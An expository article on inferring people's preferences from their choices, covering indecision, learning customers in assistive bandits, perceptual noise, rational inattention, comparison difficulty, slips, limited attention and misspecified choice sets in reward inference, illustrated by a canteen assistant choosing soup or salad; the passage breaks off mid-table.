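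In this experiment, 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but this was the answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seem to have understood the difference between not knowing and being indifferent. When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to report indifference when the gambles had similar payoffs and indecision when the payoffs were very different. If that carries over to food, we should expect people to be undecided more often between soup and salad than between two soups.

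Uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know. The figure rose to 76% in a version that hid some payoffs or wrote them as convoluted sums, so a low rate in simple gambles doesn't mean the rate is low elsewhere.

The same 639 people also had to choose between the gambles with no way to decline. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a clear preference, they now chose the other gamble, and these reversals were most common on the questions where other participants had most often said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal indecision that people don't notice in themselves, which would raise the share with incomplete preferences to 98%. That seems a stretch, and the 39% is the better number to rely on. Hard questions would lead to both "don't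 know" answers and ordinary errors, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't tell the two explanations apart.

Some evidence comes from ordinary goods. Nielsen and Rigotti describe an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people chose among headsets and could pay a small fee to put off the decision, which 35% did. The published account, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), reports that a model with incomplete but consistent preferences explains most of these people's choices better than a model with a complete ranking.

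Halevy and colleagues asked people to bet on which of two shapes was larger, so that any difficulty came from beliefs and not from tastes. Many choices fitted the standard theory. Many of the others also conflicted with a very broad class of complete preferences, including ones that favour hedging. But indecision may not always fit Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition, which allows rankings to have gaps but no cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports gaps and cycles together in its data and notes that nobody has yet tested a model with both.

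### A customer who is still finding out

In Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition of experimentation, the person already has a ranking and occasionally tries something lower down, so the dish they choose most often is the one they rank highest. A new customer who doesn't yet know what they like has no such ranking. Konovalova and Pachur's *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously* distinguishes random exploration, in which people pick at random and see what happens, from directed exploration, in which they deliberately pick something to learn about it. With either kind, a person's recorded choices can include dishes they had no opinion of when they ordered them.

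*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns only from the results. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, the assistant decides which one they get, and the person then sees the reward. The assistant sees the requests but never the rewards.

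If the customer already knows what they like and requests the best dish more often than any other, the assistant can do well by ordering whatever the customer has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from this policy stays finite however long it continues, but the policy can fail permanently with a customer who is still learning what they like.

Suppose salad is always worth 5 to the customer, while soup is worth 10 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest, for an average of 7. The customer tries soup once, on a bad day, and requests salad from then on. Salad becomes the most frequent request, the assistant orders it every day, and neither of them has a reason to go back to soup. After 99 requests for salad and one for soup, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 puts salad ahead by 4.6. But soup is better on average, and more days of salad requests would make the assistant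 more confident that salad is better.

The assistant can fix this by ordering every dish occasionally, at longer and longer intervals but without ever stopping, and ordering the most requested dish the rest of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per day then shrinks to zero, provided that the customer most often requests the dish with the best average so far. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the problem to people who avoid risky options and presents an algorithm to eliminate that bias. Avoiding risk at lunch may not be a bias, though, since a customer's preferences can include a dislike of the occasional terrible soup.

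Some learners are easier to help than their results suggest. Suppose a customer orders the same dish again after a good lunch and switches after a bad one. If soup is good on 80% of days and salad on 50%, they choose soup on 71% of days. The share would be the same if soup were good on 98% of days and salad on 95%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two dishes' failure rates. We therefore can't tell from this share whether the choice of dish matters a lot or hardly at all.

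The customer repeats a request after a good lunch and switches after a bad one, so the assistant can work out every reward it didn't see from the sequence of requests. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant paired with this customer can do as well as the best possible learner who experiences the rewards directly, although the customer alone would keep switching forever.

They then trained assistants to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds, with a reward of 1 or 0 in each round. The table compares how much the total reward changed when the assistant had the right model of the person and when it assumed that the person already knew the best option but sometimes chose another by mistake.

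| How the simulated person chooses | Right model | Assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a reward, switch after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a rule used to model human learners | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, the assistant with the wrong assumption did more harm than good. The fourth case is the rule researchers have used to describe real people, so the danger may be smaller in practice than the other rows suggest. Chan and colleagues tested no human participants. They also found that an assistant trained for the wrong kind of learner sometimes made things worse, even when it knew the person was learning.

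In another version, the assistant moved first in each round and either picked an option itself or let the person pick. The trained assistant began by choosing the options about equally often, which gave the person a fair sample of each. It then let the person pick, observed their choices, and in the remaining rounds chose the option the person seemed to prefer. An assistant trained on people who already knew their preferences skipped the sampling stage.

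## Confusion and slips: when the spread reflects difficulty, not value

A customer who has tried every dish and knows exactly what they like can still order the wrong one. They may misjudge what is on offer, for instance by thinking today's salad is bigger than it is. They may know all about both dishes but find it hard to weigh a tastier soup against a cheaper salad. Or they may decide and then tap the wrong picture. Economists call this last error a tremble, a slip that occurs with a fixed probability however large the difference in value. Any of these errors can add salads to the lunch record, even if soup is much better for the customer.

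The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes only if they depend on the difference in value in one particular way. Real mistakes also depend on how similar the dishes are, what the customer expected and whether they were looking at the screen.

### Rough impressions of numbers

When people glance at two clouds of dots, how accurately they pick the one with more dots depends on the ratio between the numbers, not the difference. Telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 100 from 120. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people use the same rough sense of number for quick decisions about money. Someone can read "$22.20" correctly and still work from an approximate impression of how much that is.

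In their model, a person chooses between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The impressions of X and C are random draws from normal distributions centred on ln X and ln C, with standard deviation ν. The person knows that these impressions are unreliable, so they pull each one towards the amounts they usually see, whose logarithms have standard deviation σ. They then take whichever option seems to have the higher expected payout. The chance that they take the gamble is

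$$P(\text{gamble}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(X/C) - \frac{1}{w}\ln(1/p)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and w is the weight that the person gives to the impression.

This person only wants to make as much money as possible, but they seem to dislike risk. Pulling both amounts towards the usual ones makes them look more alike, so a prize that is double the sure amount looks less than double. Khaw and colleagues fit the model to one player from Mosteller and Nogee's dice experiment with ν = 0.07 and σ = 0.26. With those values, the formula predicts that the player will accept a fair even-odds gamble only 31% of the time. An observer relying on that figure alone would infer a distaste for risk, and an assistant investing this person's savings might give up returns to avoid risk they don't mind.

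To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia students several hundred choices each between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a gamble with a 58% chance of paying a prize. The students' choices depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, although the results for $31.40 were somewhat out of line. If choices had depended on the gap in dollars, they should have been much more consistent with the larger sums. When the prize is twice the sure amount, the gamble is worth on average $0.89 more than a sure $5.55 and $3.55 more than a sure $22.20.

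The students who chose more randomly also tended to look more averse to risk, which makes sense if the same noise causes both. Khaw and colleagues cite a replication of that result and other experiments in which people seemed more averse to risk when they had to keep something else in mind. Fixed tastes don't easily explain why that would matter. The theory has limits, though, since people can do exact arithmetic when they make the effort, and nobody chooses $20 over $22 by mistake. It also concerns numbers, so it may apply to a dish's price or calories but explains little about how people judge its flavour.

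### Looking only as closely as it pays

People also decide how much to find out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study someone who can learn anything about the options before choosing but has to pay for what they learn. The cost is λ times the expected fall in entropy, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person would need to ask. The best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

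$$P(x, S) = \frac{q(x)\exp(v(x)/\lambda)}{\sum_{y \in S} q(y)\exp(v(y)/\lambda)}$$

where v(x) is the option's true value today and q(x) is how often the person chooses it on average, across all the situations they think they might be in. If the options look alike until the person investigates, the q's are equal and cancel out. That leaves the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, which gives it a fifth derivation. Otherwise, q tilts the choices towards whatever the person expected to be good.

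The tilt can be large. Suppose soup is better by 1 on the 65% of days when one chef is cooking, and salad is better by 1 on the other days. With λ = 1, checking very carefully isn't worth the customer's effort. They take soup on 93% of the days when it is better, but also on 63% of the days when it is worse. Overall, they take soup 82% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, that share implies an advantage of 1.55, while the true average advantage is 0.30. Even an assistant that looked only at the days when salad was better would conclude that the customer preferred soup.

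An assistant that knows who is cooking can remove the effect of habit. The odds of soup are 4.7 to 1 overall and 1.7 to 1 on the days when salad is better. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.37, or exp(−1), so salad is better by 1 on those days. If the assistant doesn't know who is cooking, it can't tell how much of the 82% overall rate of choosing soup comes from habit and how much from value.

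Matějka and McKay's model avoids the red bus problem, because someone who knows that two buses are the same can ignore one of them. In their model, adding an option can also raise the share of an existing one, which can't happen in any random utility model. Suppose a canteen's soup is slightly better than its salad when the chef is away, but a customer always takes the salad because it isn't worth asking whether the chef is in. Then the canteen adds a curry that is superb if the chef is in and inedible otherwise. Now the customer asks, and takes the soup when the chef is away. Soup's share rises from zero, although neither the soup nor the customer's taste has changed.

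All of this depends on using entropy to measure the effort of gathering information, as Matějka and McKay acknowledge. That measure suits someone who can ask any question they like, with each taking the same effort. On a real menu, the price may be in large print while the ingredients are hard to find.

### Comparisons that are hard to make

Sometimes the customer has all the information they need and the difficulty lies in putting it together. The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, allows for this by dividing the difference in utility by a measure of how different the options are:

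$$P(x, \{x,y\}) = F\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right)$$

F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2, and d is a distance. A large and a small bowl of the same soup are close together, while soup and curry are far apart.

Let F be the logistic curve from the Boltzmann rule, and suppose that the utility difference is 1 in both pairs. If the two bowls of soup are 0.5 apart, the customer chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If the soup and the curry are 4 apart, that probability is only 0.56. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 2 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. The first difference seems eight times as large as the second, and changing β can't correct this because it rescales both by the same factor.

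He and Natenzon illustrate the effect with an experiment with a known right answer. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. When the shapes were similar, 85% of answers were correct. When the shapes differed more but the gap in area was the same, 67% were correct. Using the Boltzmann rule to estimate the gaps from these percentages would make the first about two and a half times the second.

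He and Natenzon prove that pairwise choices fit the moderate utility model exactly when they are moderately transitive, meaning that if someone usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, they choose X over Z more often than they make the less frequent of those two choices, unless all three frequencies are equal. The Boltzmann rule is stricter because the difference in reward between X and Z has to equal the sum of the other two differences. Female túngara frogs choosing mates by their calls preferred male B to male A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%. The Boltzmann rule therefore predicts that they would prefer B to C in about 90% of trials. They did so in 69%, which moderate transitivity allows because it is more than 63%.

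In this model, the option chosen more often in any pair is still the better one. But the frequency no longer shows how much better it is, since 0.56 could mean that the options are nearly equal or that they are hard to compare. To tell which, an observer needs a measure of distance that doesn't depend on the choices.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measure how easy it is to compare two options. They add up the differences between the options feature by feature, weighting each feature by its value and ignoring which option each difference favours. They then divide the overall difference in value by this total. The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good on every feature, and it falls as more of the advantages cancel out.

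Their example is a choice of phone plan. Someone who uses 12 GB of data a month has a plan that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per GB. Either of these would be cheaper:

| Alternative plan | Monthly saving | Total of the differences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 a month plus $3.45 per GB | $11.95 | $12.05 | 0.99 |
| $32 a month plus $1.60 per GB | $13.15 | $55.25 | 0.24 |

The plan with the $32 fee saves more, but it takes some arithmetic to see that.

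In the experiment, participants chose plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. They picked the more expensive plan about 5% of the time when the ratio was near 1 and about five times as often when it was lowest. When a question was repeated, they also contradicted themselves more than four times as often at the lowest ratios as at the highest. Shubatt and Yang found the same relationships when they controlled for the difference in value. They found similar patterns in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates, but there they had to estimate people's tastes to decide what counted as an error. The phone plans are stronger evidence because each question had a right answer, but they test whether people can do arithmetic for someone else, which isn't quite the same as deciding what they want for themselves.

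### Difficulty or different tastes?

Having a right answer matters because a mixture of tastes can look like difficulty. *Is Complexity the Problem?* describes a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, but the paper shows that the same figures would arise if everyone had a fixed ranking, with 39% of people putting fruit snacks first and most of the others putting them last. In that experiment and in another on judging images, differences between people explained the pooled choices better than difficulty did.

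With three options, pairwise choice frequencies can never rule out a mixture of rankings in favour of moderate utility. Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability a and B over C with probability b, both at least one half. A mixture of rankings only has to satisfy the triangle inequalities, which here require the person to choose A over C with probability at least a + b − 1. Moderate transitivity requires that probability to be at least the smaller of a and b, which is never less than a + b − 1. One person's ranking can also change from day to day, so even a complete record of one customer's pairwise choices among three dishes can't rule out a mixture in favour of moderate utility. Rectangles and phone plans avoid this problem because taste doesn't affect which rectangle is larger or which plan is cheaper.

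### What difficulty does to larger menus and stated prices

In Shubatt and Yang's model, a hard comparison between two options makes choices noisier but doesn't favour the worse one. Adding a third option can bias the choice. Suppose a customer can't easily compare soup with the ordinary salad, and the canteen adds the smaller salad at the same price. The customer is sure that the ordinary salad is better than the smaller one, which raises their estimate of it relative to soup and makes them more likely to choose it. Random utility models can't produce this decoy effect, but we should expect it from someone who makes sensible use of the few comparisons they find easy.

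Difficulty also distorts the prices people state. People in Shubatt and Yang's experiments tended to choose lotteries such as a 98% chance of $4.50 over ones such as a 23% chance of $19.50, but put a higher cash value on the riskier kind. A near-certain $4.50 is easy to compare with cash. A 23% chance of $19.50 is harder to compare, so the model predicts that people will value it closer to the middle of the list of prices they are offered. The conflict disappeared when people valued both kinds of lottery by naming the chance of winning $24 that they considered equally good. Difficulty can therefore also affect Whitfill and Slocum's remedy of asking people what they would pay, because some things are harder to price than others.

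People often know when they are struggling. Shubatt and Yang's participants were less sure of their answers when the ratio was low. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found in 2023 that, in tasks about risk, beliefs and forecasts, people who were unsure gave answers closer to a middling default. An assistant might therefore try to use a customer's confidence to correct for difficulty.

Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, show why this can fail. They prove that less random choices and greater confidence don't, in general, mean that someone is choosing better. Suppose soup is better by 1 on 45% of days and salad is better by 1 on another 45%. On the remaining 10%, the soup contains an ingredient that makes it worse by 8. Compare two menus:

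- A vague menu always mentions the ingredient but describes the dishes so poorly that the customer picks the wrong one on a fifth of ordinary days.
- A vivid menu describes the dishes perfectly but leaves out the ingredient on half of the days when it matters, so that the soup looks like the better dish.

With the vivid menu, the customer chooses correctly on 95% of days, compared with 82% with the vague one. They are more consistent and have good reason to be more confident. But they lose an average of 0.40 a day to mistakes, compared with 0.18 with the vague menu. Consistency and confidence reflect how often the customer chooses wrongly, not how much the mistakes matter. Chambers and colleagues find that the three measures agree under certain restrictions on what people learn before choosing.

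### Slips of the finger

A tremble is the simplest of these errors to model. Suppose that on 10% of occasions the customer taps at random, and that otherwise they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If soup is better by 5, its share is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.944$$

An observer who leaves out the random taps takes the log odds of 94.4% and gets 2.8. The distortion grows with the true difference:

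| True difference | Share choosing the better dish | Difference inferred without trembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The random taps keep the better dish's share below 95%, so the inferred difference always stays below ln 19, or about 2.94. The inferred differences stay in the same order, but large and very large ones become almost indistinguishable.

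A single slip can also badly distort an assistant's estimate of a preference. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a customer who prefers soup to salad by 10 should choose salad about once in 22,000 lunches. An assistant using this rule would treat one mistaken tap in the first hundred lunches as strong evidence against so large a preference, whereas one that expected occasional slips would barely change its estimate.

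In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. In modeling these preferences, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because they expected people to make some errors even when one clip was clearly better.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that people paid to compare a language model's answers can be careless. One annotator sometimes labels at random and otherwise pays full attention. The other always pays partial attention, which amounts to a lower β. It can take an easy question, where the answers differ greatly in value, to tell them apart. When the difference is 1, an annotator who answers at random 10% of the time and one with a β of 0.89 both choose the better answer 70.8% of the time. When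 the difference is 5, the first is wrong 5.6% of the time and the second only 1.2%.

To monitor annotators, Liu and colleagues recommend questions that look like all the others but have nearly certain answers. In their online experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to select a particular answer. A canteen app could do the same by occasionally offering a dish alongside a plainly worse version of it. How often customers chose the worse version would give an estimate of how often they slip, though it would miss slips caused by things like a confusing picture of the soup.

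### When noise changes the majority

Random errors do not always cancel out, so a person's most common choice can be the wrong one. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) shows that this can happen when two kinds of noise occur together. The person's preferences shift from moment to moment, and noise in the response can tip the choice after the person has compared the options.

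Bhatia and Loomes give the example of a choice between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person values x dollars at x^α, and so prefers the sure $5 whenever α is below 1. Suppose α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, with an average of 0.9. The person then prefers the sure amount 60% of the time. But when they add Boltzmann noise with β = 1, the person takes the gamble 53% of the time.

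This happens because bold and cautious moods don't affect the choice equally. In a bold mood, when α is 1.4, the gamble is ahead by 3.0 and the person takes it 95% of the time. In a cautious mood, when α is 0.4, the sure amount is ahead by only 0.65, so the person still takes the gamble 34% of the time.

Comparisons between people can go wrong in the same way. Bhatia and Loomes show that a man who takes this gamble 53% of the time can be more cautious on average than a woman who takes it 47% of the time. This happens if his α fluctuates around an average of about 0.9 and hers is steady at about 0.95. In another calculation, someone whose patience fluctuates around a constant average chooses $5 now over $10 in a week 79% of the time, but chooses $5 in three months over $10 a week after that only 48% of the time. An observer could easily mistake this for a special weakness for immediate rewards.

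These calculations use invented people, so they show that such reversals can happen, not how common they are. But there is good reason to think both kinds of noise exist. Response noise alone predicts more choices of plainly inferior lotteries than people make, as in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' experiment, and preference noise alone predicts none. When Bhatia and Loomes fitted a model with both kinds to simulated choices, it recovered the right averages, but they had given the model the correct form of the noise. They say researchers can't yet identify that form from choice data alone.

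Whether the majority choice is a mistake also depends on what we want to know. Imagine a customer who prefers soup by 0.5 on 60% of days and salad by 3 on the rest. With β = 1, they order salad on about 61% of days, so their most common order is not the dish they usually prefer. But if values can be compared across days, salad is better by 0.9 on average, and an assistant placing one standing order should choose it.

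### Choices people take back

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people judge for themselves which of their choices were mistakes, rather than leaving an observer to work it out. They showed participants some standard axioms of decision theory, written as rules, and gave them a financial incentive to select the ones they wanted their decisions to follow. One was the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer it after each is mixed with the same third lottery. Participants then chose between lotteries, and when their choices broke these rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave them a chance to reconsider.

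Nielsen and Rehbeck ran their main experiment with 224 people in a laboratory at Ohio State University and a shorter one with 500 people online. In a 2019 version of the paper, they report that a majority wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. They conclude that most violations were mistakes.

One objection is that an experimenter who points out that your choices break a rule you just endorsed puts some pressure on you to revise them to fit. You might change an answer to look consistent, or because you take the question as a hint that the answer was wrong.

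Some of the evidence counts against simple compliance. The experiment also offered participants six control axioms. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 60% of participants selected all six standard axioms, but 87% selected at most one of the controls. People who agreed with whatever they saw would have selected both kinds. In the online experiment, mistakes were also related to response times and measures of cognition, which fits confusion better than compliance.

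This is convincing evidence that people sincerely liked the rules, but weaker evidence that their revisions were sincere, because someone who likes a rule may feel more pressure to obey it once an experimenter has pointed out the conflict. Even a sincere revision shows only that the two original choices were inconsistent. It doesn't show that the person wants the new pair, since changing either choice would have restored consistency.

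The objection matters more when people choose lunch than when they choose between lotteries. Someone who chose soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday hasn't broken any rule, since they may have wanted a change. If an assistant shows them both orders and asks which one was the mistake, they may name one to be helpful. The assistant would do better to ask whether they would change either order, and to make it just as easy to keep both.

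## Options the observer does not know about

A customer can choose carefully and still mislead an assistant about what they like. Suppose they always prefer salad to soup, but the salad is in a side cabinet and they notice it on only three days in ten. They take salad on those three days and soup on the other seven, which matches the original lunch record. The Boltzmann rule therefore puts soup ahead by 0.85. No positive β can correct this, because the estimate has the wrong sign.

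A person's consideration set is the part of the menu they notice or weigh. An assistant can misjudge it by including dishes the person overlooked or leaving out dishes they could have had.

Suppose this customer always notices soup but notices salad on only 30% of days. If they liked the two equally and chose each half the time when they noticed both, they would take soup on 70% + 15% = 85% of days. The dividing line between preferring salad and preferring soup is therefore 85% rather than 50%, so a soup share of 70% is evidence that they prefer salad. *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) shows that limited attention can move this line when there are two options. With three or more, opposite rankings can produce the same choice frequencies unless the attention probabilities meet some restrictive conditions. Even with two options,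 an assistant can't work out the dividing line without knowing how often the customer notices salad.

### Recovering attention from several menus

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, show how choices from several menus can reveal what a single menu hides. In their model, the person has one fixed ranking and notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others. They take the best option they notice. So they choose a if they notice it and miss everything better:

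$$P(a, S) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in S:\, b \succ a} (1 - \gamma(b))$$

Someone who notices nothing gets a default, such as going without lunch.

Suppose a customer ranks salad first, a sandwich second and soup last, and notices them on 30%, 50% and 80% of days. With all three on offer, they take soup with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. The full set of probabilities is:

| Menu | Salad | Sandwich | Soup | No lunch |
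|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad, soup | 0.30 | – | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Salad, sandwich | 0.30 | 0.35 | – | 0.35 |
| Sandwich, soup | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

An assistant that saw only the top row would rank soup above salad. In the bottom row, salad is slightly ahead, although the customer's taste and attention are the same in both rows. The sandwich takes choices away from soup but never from salad.

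This asymmetry gives away the ranking. Removing soup from the full menu leaves the other two shares unchanged, so soup is the worst of the three. Removing the sandwich doubles soup's share but does nothing to salad's, so the sandwich belongs between them. The days without lunch then reveal attention. For salad,

$$\gamma(\text{salad}) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.35}{0.10}} = 0.3$$

Each number under the square root is the chance of missing both dishes on a menu. The chances for soup and sandwich cancel, which leaves the square of the chance of missing salad.

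The method needs a record of the days when the customer bought nothing. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in a working-paper version, also consider someone who keeps looking until they notice something. With only two dishes, that person's choices fit either ranking. Seven soups and three salads could come from a salad lover who always sees soup but sees salad 30% of the time, or from a soup lover who always sees salad but sees soup 70% of the time. Our original customer ate on all ten days, so we can't tell from the record which of these two people they are.

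Even a complete record is ambiguous, because the same frequencies would arise if the customer noticed everything but was in the mood for salad on only 30% of days. Manzini and Mariotti suggest that a waiter's mistake could distinguish the two cases. If the waiter brings salad instead of the soup they ordered, a customer who had overlooked the salad will be pleased, while one who wasn't in the mood for it will be annoyed.

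The model also complicates the red bus example. Suppose a commuter prefers the bus, always has the car in mind, and notices each bus option half the time. With one bus option, they drive on half of days. If a second colour gives them another independent chance to notice a bus, they drive on only a quarter of days. The Boltzmann rule predicts a smaller drop, to a third, and even that is widely considered absurd.

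### Weaker assumptions about attention

Independent attention is a strong assumption, but with no restriction on attention, any choice frequencies fit any ranking, as Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) point out in *Revealed Attentional Interference*. The customer might notice exactly one dish each day and take it, in which case their ranking never affects what they choose.

*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) keeps one mild restriction, called monotonic attention. Removing a dish from the menu must never make the customer less likely to consider a particular set of the remaining dishes. Under this assumption, if removing b makes the customer less likely to choose a, they prefer a to b. The days when they considered a without b can't have become rarer, so some of the lost choices must come from days when they considered both and chose a.

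Decoys fit this pattern. If a smaller salad raises the ordinary salad's share from 0.3 to 0.4, we learn that the customer prefers the ordinary salad to the small one, but nothing about how the customer ranks soup. When the data satisfy regularity, as those in the table above do, we cannot infer any preferences with this method.

Cattaneo and colleagues give an example of how a less cautious model can mislead. An online shopper prefers product C to A and A to B. Her devices and search engines show her different numbers of results in different orders, so she often misses C. When all three products are available, she buys A 50% of the time, C 35% and B 15%. Logit attention, a model that gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight, fits all her choices perfectly, but the only ranking it allows is A, then B, then C, which puts her favourite last. When only two products are available,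 she chooses C over A 85% of the time and C over B 70% of the time, so even a crude count of pairwise choices would have identified her favourite. Under monotonic attention, her choices reveal only that she prefers A to B, which is correct.

An assistant can infer more from a record of choices between two dishes by assuming that the customer considers both at least a certain share of the time. A customer who prefers salad takes soup only when they don't consider salad. If they take soup on 70% of days, they can consider both dishes on at most 30%. So if we are confident that they consider both on more than 30% of days, and that they don't make slips, they must prefer soup. This assumption is much easier to examine than a full model of attention.

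A log of what the app displayed can also help. Cheung and colleagues assume that a highlighted option gets the customer's attention with some probability, and may then push other options out of mind. If salad is the customer's favourite and the app highlights it every day, but they choose it on only 30% of days, the highlight gets their attention at most 30% of the time. Under monotonic attention, violations of regularity can also set a lower limit on how often the highlight works, because something other than the customer's own attention must have caused them.

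### Testing attention with costly menus

In *Random utility and limited consideration* (2023), Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues compared these models using a large online experiment. An earlier draft, *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), reports that 2,135 people made 12,297 choices from menus covering every combination of the options. Participants had to solve a small task to understand what each option was worth, and the researchers varied the effort this took across three levels. They could always take an inferior default that needed no effort.

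When the researchers pooled the three levels, they could reject random utility but not logit attention with varied preferences. The draft reports that they rejected Manzini and Mariotti's model except where the effort was greatest. It estimates that about 24% of people at that level may have chosen a worse option than they would have with full attention, compared with 17% at the middle level and 4% at the lowest.

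The experiment is good evidence that effort changes what people consider, since logit attention could explain all three levels with the same mix of preferences and random utility could not. It is weaker evidence that logit attention is a good way to learn those preferences. Random utility also fitted the highest and lowest levels when the researchers tested them separately, and logit attention is hard to reject because it has a free weight for every consideration set. Logit attention also ranked the online shopper's favourite last.

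### Lunches missing from the record

Suppose the customer has an option that the assistant doesn't know about. Over 100 working days, they take soup on 35 and the canteen's salad on 15, and on the other 50 they buy a better salad from a shop next door. The canteen's records contain 50 lunches, 70% of them soup. The assistant again puts soup ahead of salad by 0.85, although the customer ate salad on 65 days.

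Leaving out the shop misleads the observer because the shop competes mainly with the canteen's salad. If the Boltzmann rule were true, the omission wouldn't matter, since the odds between soup and salad would be the same with or without the shop. Recording the 50 days without an order doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Manzini and Mariotti's model would treat them as days when the customer noticed nothing, and would underestimate the customer's attention.

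Another approach is to put everything unlisted into a category such as "something else". In simulations, Liao and colleagues found that fitting the Boltzmann rule to such categories could reverse the estimated order of two listed options. They prove that either of two conditions makes a category safe, in the sense that ordinary random utility still applies:

- Everyone ranks the options inside the category next to one another, with no outside option in between.
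- The mix of options inside the category doesn't change with the rest of the menu.

"Salads from elsewhere" is therefore probably a better category than "something else", which might mean the salad shop one day and a skipped lunch another.

An option can also matter even if nobody can order it. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), noticing one option can bring another to mind, so a sold-out curry that is still on the board might remind the customer of the salad. If the data leave out such options, it can be hard to separate the influences on what the customer notices first.

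Records of which menus people saw are useful even when the menus depend on people's tastes. In the food-delivery example, Wang combines the orders from each list with how often the platform showed that list. These data alone are enough to work out that the old sushi restaurant would get exactly 50% of orders if everyone saw the short list, and between 45% and 50% if everyone saw the longer one, which rules out the apparent decoy effect.

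We can answer some questions without knowing which options people considered. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, study how much money would compensate people for a price change. Suppose a canteen sells only soup and salad, and salad goes up by £1. The share of customers for whom 30p would be enough compensation equals the share who would take soup if salad cost 30p more and everyone had 30p more to spend. People who never notice salad and people who would never choose it both lose nothing from the price rise, so the calculation doesn't need to distinguish them.

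This holds if people keep considering the same dishes when prices change. If some stop considering dishes that have become expensive, the calculation can understate their losses. The calculation also doesn't help an assistant decide whether to point out the salad, because that depends on the difference it leaves out.

### Wrong lists in reward inference

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines this problem in robots that learn from people. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

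A robot can sometimes tell that its list of the person's options is wrong, because the person chooses something that isn't on it. Freedman and colleagues study errors that are harder to spot, where the choice is on the list but the list is wrong in other ways. They sort these errors by whether the robot has left options out, added options the person didn't have, or done both, and by whether the best option was available to the person.

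Simulated people demonstrated routes through four grids containing lava, with 24 trials for each class of error. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that learned from the same demonstration with the correct list.

| Class | Error in the robot's list | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Options left out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Options added | Yes | −0.04 |
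| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Options added | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.06 |

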